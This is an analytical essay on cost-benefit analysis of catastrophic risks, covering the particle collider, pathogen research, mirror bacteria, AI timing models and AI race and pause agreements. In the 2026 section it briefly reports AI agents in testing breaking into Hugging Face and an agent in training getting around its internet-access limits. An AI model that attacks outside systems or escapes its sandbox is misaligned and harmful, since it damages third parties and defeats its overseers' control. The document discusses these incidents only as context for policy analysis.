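| Item | Posner's assumption | Present value over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits of the research | $250m a year | $2.1 billion |
| Building and running the collider | | −$1.7 billion |
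| Risk of extinction | 1 in 10 million a year, with a loss of $600 trillion | −$0.5 billion |
| **Net benefit** | | **−$0.1 billion** |

Posner reached $600 trillion by valuing each of six billion lives at $50,000 and doubling the total to allow for future generations. He chose a probability between the limits that two teams of physicists had published. He admitted that he had plucked the benefits "out of the air" and thought he had overstated them in the collider's favor. By his figures, refraining gives up $2.1 billion in benefits but saves $1.7 billion in costs and avoids $0.5 billion in expected losses, for a net gain of $0.1 billion.

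That margin is too thin to survive much disagreement. Each row of the next table changes one of Posner's assumptions and keeps the rest.

| Change | Net benefit of running the collider |
|---|---|
| Future generations do not count | $0.2 billion |
| Benefits of $350m a year | $0.8 billion |
| $5m per life instead of $50,000 | −$51 billion |
| Risk of 1 in 50 million over ten years, one team's main limit | $0.4 billion |
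| Risk of 1 in 100,000 over ten years, the other team's weakest limit | −$4.7 billion |
| Construction money already spent | $0.5 billion |

The last row applies to anyone who had to decide in 2000 whether to switch on the collider. The laboratory had already spent the roughly $600m it cost to build, so running it could have been worthwhile even if building it had not been.

Johnson redid the calculation with $350 million a year in benefits and $35,000 per life, which he considered just as defensible as Posner's choices. He got a net benefit of $1.1 billion. He seems to have left out Posner's doubling for future lives, which would reduce the net benefit to about $0.9 billion. He concluded that the result had no real meaning.

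### Is a life worth less when the risk is tiny?

Posner cut the usual value of $5m per life by 99%, to $50,000. He assumed a risk to each person of 1 in a million over ten years. He argued that wage studies do not cover such small risks, and that people have so much trouble grasping them that they might ask for no compensation at all. His cut lowers the compensation each person would want for bearing the risk from $5 to 5 cents.

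Johnson objected that someone killed by an unlikely accident is just as dead as someone killed by a likely one. He wrote that if people demand less money per unit of risk when the risk is tiny, that shows only that they handle small risks irrationally, and cost-benefit analysis is meant to keep such mistakes out of decisions. His objection goes too far for large risks, where people's limited wealth does change the price per unit of risk. But Parson points out that in standard models the value per life becomes constant once the risk falls below roughly 1 in 1,000. He adds that people often overestimate tiny risks that are unfamiliar or dreadful, and the risk from a strangelet is both.

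So Posner's cut is hard to justify. Without it, and at his probability of disaster, the collider fails the cost-benefit test by a wide margin. It would have needed benefits of about $6 billion a year to break even.

Johnson thought cost-benefit analysis would still fail with a better value per life. When he counted everyone who might live in the next five billion years, the loss came to nearly $4 septillion (4 followed by 24 zeros). He also noted that American courts award nothing for death itself, only for survivors' losses and the victim's suffering before death, so a lawyer could argue that a quick extinction costs nothing. He wanted judges to ask instead how far they could trust the scientists, considering how new the theory was, how complicated the argument was, and whether the experts' careers depended on the answer.

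His history of a later controversy shows why that matters. In 1999 physicists said that no accelerator in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. Two years later, theorists showed that the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva might, if space has extra dimensions. The next argument for safety was that any such black hole would evaporate. In 2004 a respected expert on black hole evaporation questioned that, and by 2008 the laboratory was relying on a third argument, based partly on the survival of certain stars. The collider may have been safe throughout, but when a calculation puts the odds of disaster at one in a trillion, the chance that the calculation is wrong is far larger. If 1 in 1,000 such arguments is mistaken, and disaster would follow in 1 in 1,000 of those cases, the risk is 1 in a million.

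Many physicists reject such a cost-benefit analysis from the start. The Harvard physicist Gary Feldman told The Harvard Crimson that weighing risks against benefits is useful only if the risk is above zero.

### A much stricter limit

Adrian Kent, a Cambridge physicist, thought his colleagues had been careless for a different reason. They had published upper limits on the collider's risk and called them reassuring. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) multiplied those limits by the world's population. One team's main limit, 1 in 50 million over ten years, allows for up to 120 expected deaths, and the other team's weakest limit allows for up to 60,000. Kent argued that no government would have approved the collider if it were certain to kill 120 bystanders, so a limit that allows for 120 expected deaths is not good enough by itself. He stressed that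 these were limits, not estimates, and that the true risk might be zero.

Kent then looked for a consistent standard. British rules for nuclear waste aimed to keep the yearly chance of an accident that might kill about five people below 1 in a million. If the acceptable chance falls in proportion to the number of deaths, the yearly chance of killing six billion people should be far below 1 in 10¹⁵. When he also counted future generations, he put the limit at 1 in 10²².

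Cost-benefit analysis could not produce that limit. Even at $5m per life, doubled to account for future generations, a yearly risk of 1 in 10¹⁵ has an expected cost of $60 a year. Any collider that produced something of value would justify that cost. The waste rules are just as strict in money terms, since a 1 in a million yearly chance of five deaths has an expected cost of $25 a year. Regulators can afford such rules only where extra safety is cheap.

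Kent partly accepted this objection, agreeing that basic research might lead to a discovery that saves many lives and that even a small chance of this could outweigh a minute risk. But he replied that his first argument already allows for the benefits, because people who know what the collider offers would still refuse to sacrifice 120 lives for it. This reply is stronger than his numerical limits. The arithmetic also supports it, since 120 deaths at $5m each cost $600m, more than the $400m by which the benefits in Posner's analysis exceed the collider's costs.

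Some officials suggested accepting any artificial risk smaller than the natural risk from asteroids. Kent answered that a company whose product killed 10,000 people a year could not excuse itself by pointing out that far more die of old age.

He also thought the collider could have been delayed rather than abandoned. More theoretical work and a cautious series of preliminary experiments could have tightened the limits first.

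### Experiments on pathogens

Some laboratories modify viruses to learn which changes would make them spread more easily or cause worse disease. In October 2014 the US government paused funding for such experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS while it studied their risks and benefits. The main study, *Risk and Benefit Analysis of Gain of Function Research* (2016) by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, does not give a figure for the experiments' net benefit.

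Gryphon estimated how much each kind of modification would raise the danger of a laboratory accident compared with the unmodified virus. It mostly avoided absolute probabilities because the records of laboratory mistakes were too poor. It described the benefits in words, such as better vaccines or earlier warning of dangerous strains, and considered whether safer experiments could provide them.

The cost of a ban often depends on how much researchers could learn by safer means. If they could learn nine-tenths as much from harmless influenza strains, a ban on experiments with dangerous ones would forgo only the remaining tenth of the benefit. An analyst who counts the whole value of influenza research as the cost of the ban overstates that cost tenfold.

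Scientists who did estimate absolute risks disagreed widely. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby calculated in 2014 that a year of such work in one laboratory causes between 2,000 and 1.4 million deaths on average, because it has a small chance of starting a pandemic. If each life is valued at $3 million, the research would need to bring benefits of at least $6 billion per laboratory each year to outweigh those deaths. Ron Fouchier, who had made a bird flu virus that spread between ferrets, replied that his precautions made a pandemic so unlikely that nobody should expect one in the lifetime of the universe. Estimating the benefits of the research could not settle such a large disagreement about its risks.

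The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and began to review experiments one by one. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for dangerous work of this kind until they had a new policy.

### Mirror bacteria

The molecules of living things are left- or right-handed, like gloves. Proteins consist of left-handed amino acids, and DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise such an organism and that viruses and predators might be unable to attack it, so it could spread largely unchecked through people, animals and plants. The 38, some of whom had earlier hoped to create mirror life, asked researchers not to attempt it and funders not to pay for it.

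Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, and the scientists thought it would take at least a decade. In 2025 UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium. Scientists were still debating which research to allow, for instance whether to permit making a mirror-image version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins. So far, restraint has depended mainly on scientists and funders choosing not to proceed.

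The known cost of not making mirror bacteria is small. Mirror-image molecules could make good drugs because the body's enzymes cannot easily break them down, but chemists can make many of them without living mirror cells. The bacteria might only make production cheaper. Even if that saved $10 billion a year, a deliberately generous figure, a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 2.5 million would cancel the saving, counting 8.2 billion people at $3m per life. The warning about mirror bacteria rests on theory, and the real risk could be lower than that. But researchers have invested little in them, no industry depends on them, and a later generation that understood the danger better could still decide to make them.

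### Stopping science for a year

Few technologies are so easy to single out. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together "that it is never possible to separate the lions from the lambs". Clancy, an economist at the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, therefore asked whether faster science is good overall.

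Clancy compares the normal course of science with one in which all research stops for a year and then resumes. In the second case, every later discovery comes a year late, so people are slightly poorer and less healthy than they would have been. But they also enter a year later what he calls the time of perils, the period in which terrorists could engineer viruses worse than any in nature.

The forgone benefits are large. In his preferred model, the average dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. If extinction is impossible, pausing science is worthwhile only if the new dangers would kill more than about 0.15% of people each year, or 12 million at today's population.

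Clancy compared this threshold with answers from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament of experts and skilled forecasters. The experts gave an 8% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill over 1% of humanity by 2050, and the forecasters gave 1.5%. The experts' answers imply a chance of roughly 0.36% a year from 2030 to 2050, the most dangerous period in their forecasts. Each such pandemic would have to kill about 40% of humanity on average for the risk to reach Clancy's threshold, so science easily passes the test.

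Including the risk of extinction changes the result. Clancy estimates that the experts' forecasts imply a yearly extinction risk 140 times as high as the forecasters' do. In one version of his model, the experts' figure makes faster science harmful if humanity's future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare. With the forecasters' figure, the threshold would be on the order of 14,000 years. Clancy leans towards the forecasters, but the choice between the two groups affects the result more than anything he could measure about the benefits of research.

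### Should a single planner build advanced AI?

Before he modelled safety spending, Jones asked in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024) how long people should use a technology that makes them richer and might kill them. Suppose AI raises consumption by 10% a year and brings a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and people can stop at any time and keep what they have gained. They should continue as long as

growth rate ÷ yearly risk > value of a year of life, in years of consumption

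The left side is 10. Jones sets the right side at 6 today, so the gamble is worth taking at first. As people grow richer, the right side rises because another dollar matters less to them and another year of life matters more. They should stop when it reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on η, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

| η | Years of AI before stopping | Consumption at the end, compared with today | Total risk of extinction accepted |
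|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4.4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2.4% |

When η is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, so a gamble could always bring more welfare, but welfare has an upper limit when η is 2, however much consumption grows.

Jones found that people should accept much more risk if AI also lengthens lives, because extra years do not lose their value as extra dollars do. Someone who has a 1% chance of dying each year and discounts the future by 1% a year has the equivalent of 50 years ahead of them. If AI halved their yearly chance of dying, they would have 67, so they would break even on a 25% risk of immediate death even if their income never rose.

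Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider a single gamble. If it succeeds, an AI that shares human goals runs the economy, which grows by perhaps 30% a year instead of 1.75%. If it fails, everyone dies at once. The second column of the table gives the largest risk their planner would accept at a discount rate of 3%. The other two columns are calculated from their formula.

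| η | Risk accepted | Value of a year of life that this implies | Risk accepted with Jones's value of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 11 years of consumption | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 430 years of consumption | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 47,000 years of consumption | 8% |

The economists prefer an η above 1 and conclude that almost no risk is acceptable. But much of their caution comes from the value of life implied by their starting point. Their results match an economy in which consumption could fall to about 1/47,000 of today's level, or from $56,000 per person to a little over a dollar a year, before life stopped being worth living. With η at 2, that threshold makes a year of life worth 47,000 years of consumption, whereas official American values imply about 11. If a year of life is instead worth six years of consumption, as in Jones, a planner with the same η accepts thousands of times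 as much risk.

Growiec and Prettner also conclude that the planner would pay a great deal to make AI safer. With η at 1.5, their formula implies that people in the fast-growing economy would permanently give up 99.5% of their consumption to remove a 1% risk of extinction. With Jones's value of life, they would give up about a third. Either figure would justify far more spending than anyone has proposed, if the spending removed the risk.

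The timing of the danger also matters. With η at 1.5, the same planner would accept *certain* extinction if it came at least 196 years after AI took over, because a 3% discount rate gives almost no weight to the years after that. Anyone who finds this conclusion monstrous should object to the discount rate.

All these models assume a planner who decides for everyone and can stop the technology. Growiec and Prettner note that in practice a few political leaders or company executives may decide, and that they may fear the risk less than most people do. If rivals would continue anyway, one party's refusal reduces the risk much less.

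### A delay or a permanent ban

A permanent ban gives up all the benefits of a technology, whereas a delay only postpones them. A technology might be worth $1 trillion a year for ever but carry a one-off 0.1% chance of killing everyone when people first use it. At a discount rate of 3%, a permanent ban would give up $33 trillion. If 8.2 billion lives are worth $3m each, removing the risk is worth about $25 trillion, so the ban would cost more than it is worth. Waiting a year would cost about $1 trillion, which is worthwhile if a year of safety work lowers the risk by at least 0.004 percentage points, or a twenty-fifth of the total.

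The philosopher Nick Bostrom examines this choice for AI in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He counts only people now alive, and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, since everyone will otherwise die of something. If people have 40 years left on average, and a successful superintelligence would end ageing and give them 1,400 years instead, building it raises their life expectancy unless the risk of extinction exceeds 97%.

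That limit depends on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence gave people 50 years instead of 40, the same reasoning would allow a risk of at most 20%.

Even if the gamble is worth taking, it may be better to take it later. About 0.75% of humanity dies each year, and people who die during a delay lose the longer life the technology might have given them. If the risk of extinction is 20%, waiting a year helps the living only if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.6 percentage points. Safety research might lower the risk that quickly for a short time, especially once there is a finished system to study, but probably not for decades. In Bostrom's models, the best policy is often to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully. He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

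Counting future generations shifts the emphasis from haste to safety. In a 2003 essay, Bostrom argued that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years, because the future is so long that even such a delay would use up little of it. His two analyses give opposite advice about haste, and they differ mainly in whose lives they count.

A delay can also make people less safe. Clancy describes a model by Leopold Aschenbrenner in which richer societies spend more on safety, so slower growth keeps humanity in the dangerous period for longer. But even a short delay to progress in biology could be very valuable if AI produced defences against engineered viruses in the meantime.

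### Benefits that nobody can list

The benefits of a new field of science are much harder to estimate than the cost of a telescope, whose engineers know what they are buying even if the budget overruns. In 1989 Tim Berners-Lee invented the World Wide Web at CERN, the laboratory near Geneva, partly to manage information for its next collider. An analyst in 1980 could not have listed the web among the benefits of particle physics. Without CERN, someone else would probably have invented something similar a few years later, so the forgone benefit is the value of having the web sooner, not its whole value. Estimating that benefit requires working out what would have happened if the laboratory had never existed.

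The people who want to proceed with a dangerous experiment or technology know more about its benefits than anyone else does, and they have reason to exaggerate them. A finance ministry can check a budget against invoices, but it has no records for checking the benefits a physicist hopes for.

Supporters of cost-benefit analysis can reasonably reply that, although nobody can value a particular undiscovered technology, economists can estimate the average return on research, as Clancy did. That average is a fair guide to science as a whole, but a poor one to mirror bacteria, which have few known uses, or to an AI that might do most of the world's work.

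Posner argued that a rough calculation is better than none, since officials who refuse to make one still decide. Parson doubted that such numbers would settle the matter, but agreed that calculating them forces people to ask what a collider is for and who bears its risks. He expected the decision to depend on a conflict between prudence and the pursuit of knowledge. Officials can debate that conflict more usefully once they know how large the benefits would need to be. At $5m per life, Posner's collider needed benefits of $6 billion a year, which even its admirers did not claim.

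## What can cost-benefit analysis say about mutual restraint in a race?

A laboratory that declines a dangerous experiment removes the danger only if nobody else runs it. When several companies or countries are racing to build the same technology, one that holds back may lose to a less careful rival. Cost-benefit analysis ranks the options open to a single decision-maker and treats what everyone else does as part of the baseline. That works for a town choosing a flood wall, because the river doesn't respond to the decision. In a race, each rival's choice can change what the others do, and none of them can decide alone that everyone will hold back.

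### Two racers and one prize

Suppose two racers compete for a prize worth 100, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of their total effort. Economists call this a Tullock contest, after Gordon Tullock, who analysed such contests in 1980. Each racer can spend either 12.5 or 25 on effort. The table gives a racer's expected winnings minus its spending.

| | Rival spends 12.5 | Rival spends 25 |
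|---|---|---|
| Racer spends 12.5 | 37.5 | 20.8 |
| Racer spends 25 | 41.7 | 25.0 |

If both racers cut their spending from 25 to 12.5, each saves 12.5 and still has an even chance of winning. Someone who could choose for both would therefore make the cut. But each racer does better by spending 25 rather than 12.5, whichever the other chooses, so both spend 25. They are in a prisoner's dilemma, as two nuclear-armed rivals may be.

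A racer that breaks a promise to hold back spends an extra 12.5 and raises its chance of winning from a half to two-thirds. The better odds are worth 16.7, so it makes a net gain of 4.2, while its rival loses 16.7. In an analysis that covers both racers, the 16.7 is a transfer that cancels out, as a tax does, so the net result is a loss of 12.5.

Suppose effort also brings a risk of catastrophe, at 0.2 percentage points for each unit the two racers spend in total. The risk is 5% if both hold back, 7.5% if one races and 10% if both do. Each racer gains 4.2 by racing but adds 2.5 percentage points to the risk. Racing therefore remains the better choice for each racer unless its own loss from a catastrophe exceeds about 167, which is the gain divided by 0.025.

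Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of 100 to each racer and 10,000 to the rest of the world. Each racer chooses to race because its gain of 4.2 exceeds its own expected loss of 2.5. That decision imposes an average loss of 19.2 on its rival and 250 on everyone else. Because of these externalities, each racer can calculate correctly and the result can still be terrible for the world. A government with authority over both racers could charge them 20.2 per unit of effort, the expected catastrophe loss that each unit imposes on others, but no government has that authority over a foreign rival.

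The result also depends on whether one racer's restraint lowers the risk. Suppose only the faster racer's effort matters, and each unit of it adds 0.4 percentage points of risk. The risk is still 5% if both hold back and 10% if both race. But if the rival is racing anyway, holding back removes no risk, so racing is the better choice however bad the catastrophe would be. If the rival holds back, racing adds 5 points, and a racer that would lose more than 83 in a catastrophe prefers to hold back too. Two such racers no longer face a prisoner's dilemma, because each will hold back if it is confident that the other will.

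Small changes in the assumptions can therefore reverse the conclusion, which helps explain why published models disagree. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the players race "regardless of how large the catastrophe is". *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

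### Getting ahead by cutting corners

AI developers can also get ahead by taking fewer precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models such a race between n teams. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the first powerful AI. That AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

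Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. If e is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely if the team wins, which it does one time in n. The two effects balance when

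s = μ ÷ (e × n)

or at full safety if that number is above 1. Armstrong and colleagues derived similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table applies their formulas to capabilities between 0 and 1.5.

| Teams | Enmity | Chance of disaster if teams know nothing | If each team knows its own capability | If teams know everyone's capability |
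|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 5 | 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |

Less enmity and fewer teams each make disaster less likely in every row. More competition, the economists' usual remedy, would therefore make matters worse here. However, more teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams then take risks and the winner among many teams is unlikely to be weak. For example, if capabilities range up to 5 and enmity is 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

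Surprisingly, the race is safest when teams don't know their own or each other's capabilities. A team that learns it is weak will take more risks to catch up, and two teams that learn they are close will both take fewer precautions. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that it may sometimes be better for teams to keep what they know to themselves, but add that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust an agreement needs.

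Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dispute the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. Because research involves luck, a lead in their model only improves a team's odds, by an amount that depends on what they call decisiveness. A lead of 0.5 gives a 62% chance of winning when decisiveness is 1 and a 99% chance when it is 10.

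They found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because it is then worth taking a large risk to gain a small lead. They also found that public knowledge of everyone's capabilities is safer than private knowledge, except in very decisive races. When capabilities are public, rivals who are far apart compete less and rivals who are close cut more corners, but the first effect is usually larger. Their historical example is the atomic bomb. Albert Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

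The case for secrecy depends on how much luck the race involves. Nobody has measured this for AI, so an analyst can't assume that either secrecy or openness would make the race safer.

Another disputed assumption is about who a disaster would harm. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that in the 2013 model a disaster harms all the firms equally. *To regulate or not* (2019) assumes instead that the risk falls only on the player who ignores safety. If so, each developer's private calculation already includes the harm from a disaster it causes. This may fit a faulty product that ruins the company selling it, but not extinction, which would kill everyone.

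Neither version includes harm to people outside the race. The disaster is worth 0 to each team and winning is worth 1, whether the disaster destroys a company or kills eight billion people. The percentages in the table are therefore predictions of what teams would do under certain assumptions, and an analyst would still have to work out the harm to everyone else.

### Rivals who can watch each other

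In the 2013 model, each team chooses its level of safety once and never reacts to the others. Real competitors can slow down, watch what the others do, and punish cheating by speeding up again.

Two racers could repeat their contest every year, with each holding back until it catches the other cheating and racing in every year after that. A cheater would gain 4.2 a year until its rival noticed and lose 12.5 a year from then on. If the contest has an even chance of ending for good each year, cheating is worthwhile only if it stays hidden for more than two years. The racers can then hold back without a treaty or a court, as long as each can see what the other is doing.

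*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that develop a technology until each decides to stop for good. The further the leading firm goes, the higher the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, neither will go beyond a certain limit. They reach it when one more step would raise a firm's profits, in percentage terms, by no more than the rate at which disaster strikes.

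That limit can still be high. With one set of values from the paper, firms stop once they have run a 22% risk of disaster if they would split the market evenly regardless of what they do. If the firm that is ahead gets a larger share, they may continue until they have run a 78% risk. These percentages come from applying the paper's formulas and are not forecasts about AI.

When firms are slow to detect that a rival has stopped, racing forever can become self-enforcing, which makes disaster certain. Firms also race to disaster when trust is low, meaning that each thinks its rival is quite likely to be reckless and never stop. When trust is moderate, faster detection can do harm, because each firm would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped than stop first.

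*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can pause and resume. Safety research advances at a steady speed, and the danger begins when the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety research. If the danger is low, the firms always race. If it is high, they keep pace with safety research out of self-interest. In between, they might do either, depending on what each expects of the other.

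Here "high" means high relative to the firms' profits. Suppose that profits grow by 20% a year when both firms develop at full speed, that safety research advances half as fast, and that the risk is constant once capability gets ahead of safety research. By the paper's formula, the two firms together earn more by slowing down only if the risk of disaster from racing is above 10% a year. If the disaster were extinction, a 10% yearly risk would mean an average of 820 million deaths a year. The economists note that firms would slow down more readily if they took any account of the harm to others.

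### Pauses and promises in 2026

In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. According to Fudenberg and Koh, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, agreed that this would be better for the world but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Both were describing the top row of the first table, where holding back works well if the rival also holds back and badly if it doesn't.

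The next month, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development on its own whenever its safeguards were inadequate. The news site Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This condition has some logic, because a company far ahead can wait and still be ahead afterwards, whereas one in a close race loses its position and may not make anyone safer. In the pacing strategy that Fudenberg and Koh describe, the leader waits until either safety research or its rival catches up. But the promise then lapses when the race is closest, which is when developers have the most reason to cut corners.

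Both companies paused some of their work in the summer anyway. OpenAI suspended part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Anthropic wrote in August that it had stopped some higher-risk training for several weeks. In September, OpenAI announced a wider pause after an agent in training got around the limits on its internet access.

A company can apply ordinary cost-benefit analysis to a pause like these, because it alone decides when to stop and restart. If a new model would bring in $10 billion a year, a delay of two weeks costs the company about $385 million in sales. The cost to society may be much smaller, because some customers will buy a rival's model instead, and those sales are a transfer between companies. Society loses the value that customers would have gained from having the new model two weeks sooner.

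These pauses show that companies will sometimes stop without a promise from their rivals, at least for a few weeks after an accident of their own. They are weak evidence of whether a company would accept a delay long enough for rivals to overtake it.

In September, Amodei (2026) asked for something more lasting. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that AI was helping to build its successors and that a more capable version of the swarm that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage. He proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and that governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian countries. Anthropic committed only to the first of these.

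He thought that slowing down might gain an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability, and that researchers could use this time to greatly reduce the risk. He was not asking companies to stop training models, so the benefits forgone are those lost to a delay, not to a permanent ban.

Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company would also admit outside evaluators. Elon Musk, who also supported the essay, said research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding a model protects the public from its misuse but does much less about dangers that arise during development. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, came from agents that OpenAI was testing internally. An analyst who counted the cost of keeping a model from customers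 would have to avoid crediting that decision with the safety gained by slower research.

### Who gains from slowing down?

Karpf (2026) objected in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the call came from the company that was winning the race and preparing to sell its shares. He agreed that the race was dangerous but did not think the industry should police itself.

A slowdown that preserved the current ranking would help the leader, though part of its gain would only be a transfer from its rivals. But if a few companies agree to hold back, they may also find it easier to keep prices high, and customers who stop buying as a result are worse off without anyone gaining. Competition law restricts such agreements partly for this reason, and Amodei accepts that companies would need the government's help. These effects are a reason for someone other than the companies to do the analysis, though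 they don't show that the danger is smaller than he says.

Other critics fear that a rival country would take the lead. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes the view that a country, usually the United States, should try to build artificial general intelligence before anyone else. Its supporters oppose rules that slow their own developers, want to slow competitors, and assume that some other country is racing or soon will be. The paper argues that racing is a mistake even for a country that cares only about its own interests.

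According to *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by the newsletter writer Alberto, President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". China's state-run *Global Times* called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Amodei wants to deny China advanced chips so that it does not overtake the United States during a slowdown, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Denying China chips may make Americans more willing to slow down, but it gives China less reason to join them.

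The fear of falling behind can go into the calculation as the cost of being cheated. If p is the chance that the rival keeps an agreement,

net gain from signing = p × G − (1 − p) × H

where G is what a country gains if the rival complies and H is what it loses if the rival cheats, both compared with having no agreement. In the example with two racers, and leaving out the catastrophe, G is 12.5 and H is 4.2. The last column of the table assumes that being overtaken in secret would also cost a country 100 in lost security.

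| Chance that the rival complies | Net gain from signing | Net gain if being overtaken in secret costs another 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.2 | −45.8 |
| 90% | 10.8 | 0.8 |
| 99% | 12.3 | 11.3 |

Without the extra loss, signing is worthwhile as long as the chance that the rival cheats is no more than 75%. The extra loss lowers that limit to about 11%. People who disagree about an AI treaty may therefore agree about how trustworthy China or the United States is, and differ only about how bad it would be to come second.

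Including the risk of catastrophe in the analysis makes an agreement more attractive, because even a partly successful one lowers total effort and therefore the risk. But if the risk depends only on the leading country's effort, a treaty that the rival breaks does not reduce it.

### The price of an agreement

Verification is the easiest part of mutual restraint to cost. If six AI companies each host 20 evaluators at $1 million a year per person, the total is $120 million a year. At a value of $3 million for each person alive today, this spending breaks even if it lowers the yearly chance of extinction by 1 in 205 million.

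Evaluators' salaries may cost less than the delays they cause. If their checks delay the $10 billion model by a month, its developer loses about $830 million in sales. Companies also have to trust outsiders with their secrets. But evaluators inside a company can see its unreleased models, which matters because Fudenberg and Koh found that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress until they deploy it. A cheater can then build a larger lead before anyone responds.

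Some of this cost may arise even without an agreement to slow down. In September 2026 six American companies signed a White House accord on AI. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes it as a set of voluntary commitments. The companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to aim for a board committee to review compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. These targets do not limit how fast the companies may advance. But if they have already hired the auditors, an analyst should count only the extra cost of having them check the pace too.

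Evaluators at American companies can't see a secret project in China, and inspecting one would require the Chinese government's consent. As with arms treaties, the obstacle is more likely to be secrecy than money. A country that fears being overtaken also needs very reliable inspections. In the last column of the table, an agreement with 90% compliance is barely worth signing, while one with 99% compliance is worth almost as much as one with perfect compliance.

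Penalties can partly make up for weak inspections. A racer gains 4.2 by cheating, so a penalty above 8.3 deters cheating if inspectors catch half of all cheats. If they catch only a tenth, the penalty has to exceed 42. A court can impose fines on that scale within one country, but between countries the penalty might be a trade restriction that also hurts whoever imposes it. Fudenberg and Koh mention proposals to uphold cooperation between the United States and China by threatening to sabotage or destroy a rival's data centres. Such a threat does little harm until someone carries it out, so an analyst would have to include the chance that it leads to war.

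A reward could persuade a country to show restraint where a penalty would not. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the lagging country gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The leader loses part of its advantage, but the shared knowledge may benefit the world as a whole, so a government can lose much more from the pact than humanity does.

The chance that a rival will cheat is the hardest of these inputs to estimate. It also depends on the agreement itself, since better inspections and heavier penalties give a rival less reason to cheat. An analyst who estimates the chance from past treaties and keeps it fixed will undervalue inspections and penalties.

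### Why data-centre budgets are not the saving

In the first example, the racers halved their spending by holding back. The AI companies Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, mostly on data centres, according to a count reported by Tom's Hardware. Halving that through similar restraint would seem to save more than $360 billion a year.

But the racers' effort had no use except to win a fixed prize. Data centres also run the models people use now, store files and host websites, and companies would still want them if nobody trained a more powerful AI. Safety research needs computing power too. If a fifth of the $725 billion were for developing new frontier models, an agreement that halved that part would reduce spending by $72.5 billion.

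Even this figure would be too high if the companies only postponed the spending, because delaying $72.5 billion by a year saves about $2 billion at a discount rate of 3%. The saving also excludes money already spent on buildings and chips. Part of a chip's price is profit for its maker, so some of what a company saves by buying fewer chips is the chipmaker's loss.

The analyst then has to subtract the value of what the cancelled data centres would have produced. An agreement could also temporarily raise spending if companies expect it to collapse and buy extra chips to be ready to race when it does.
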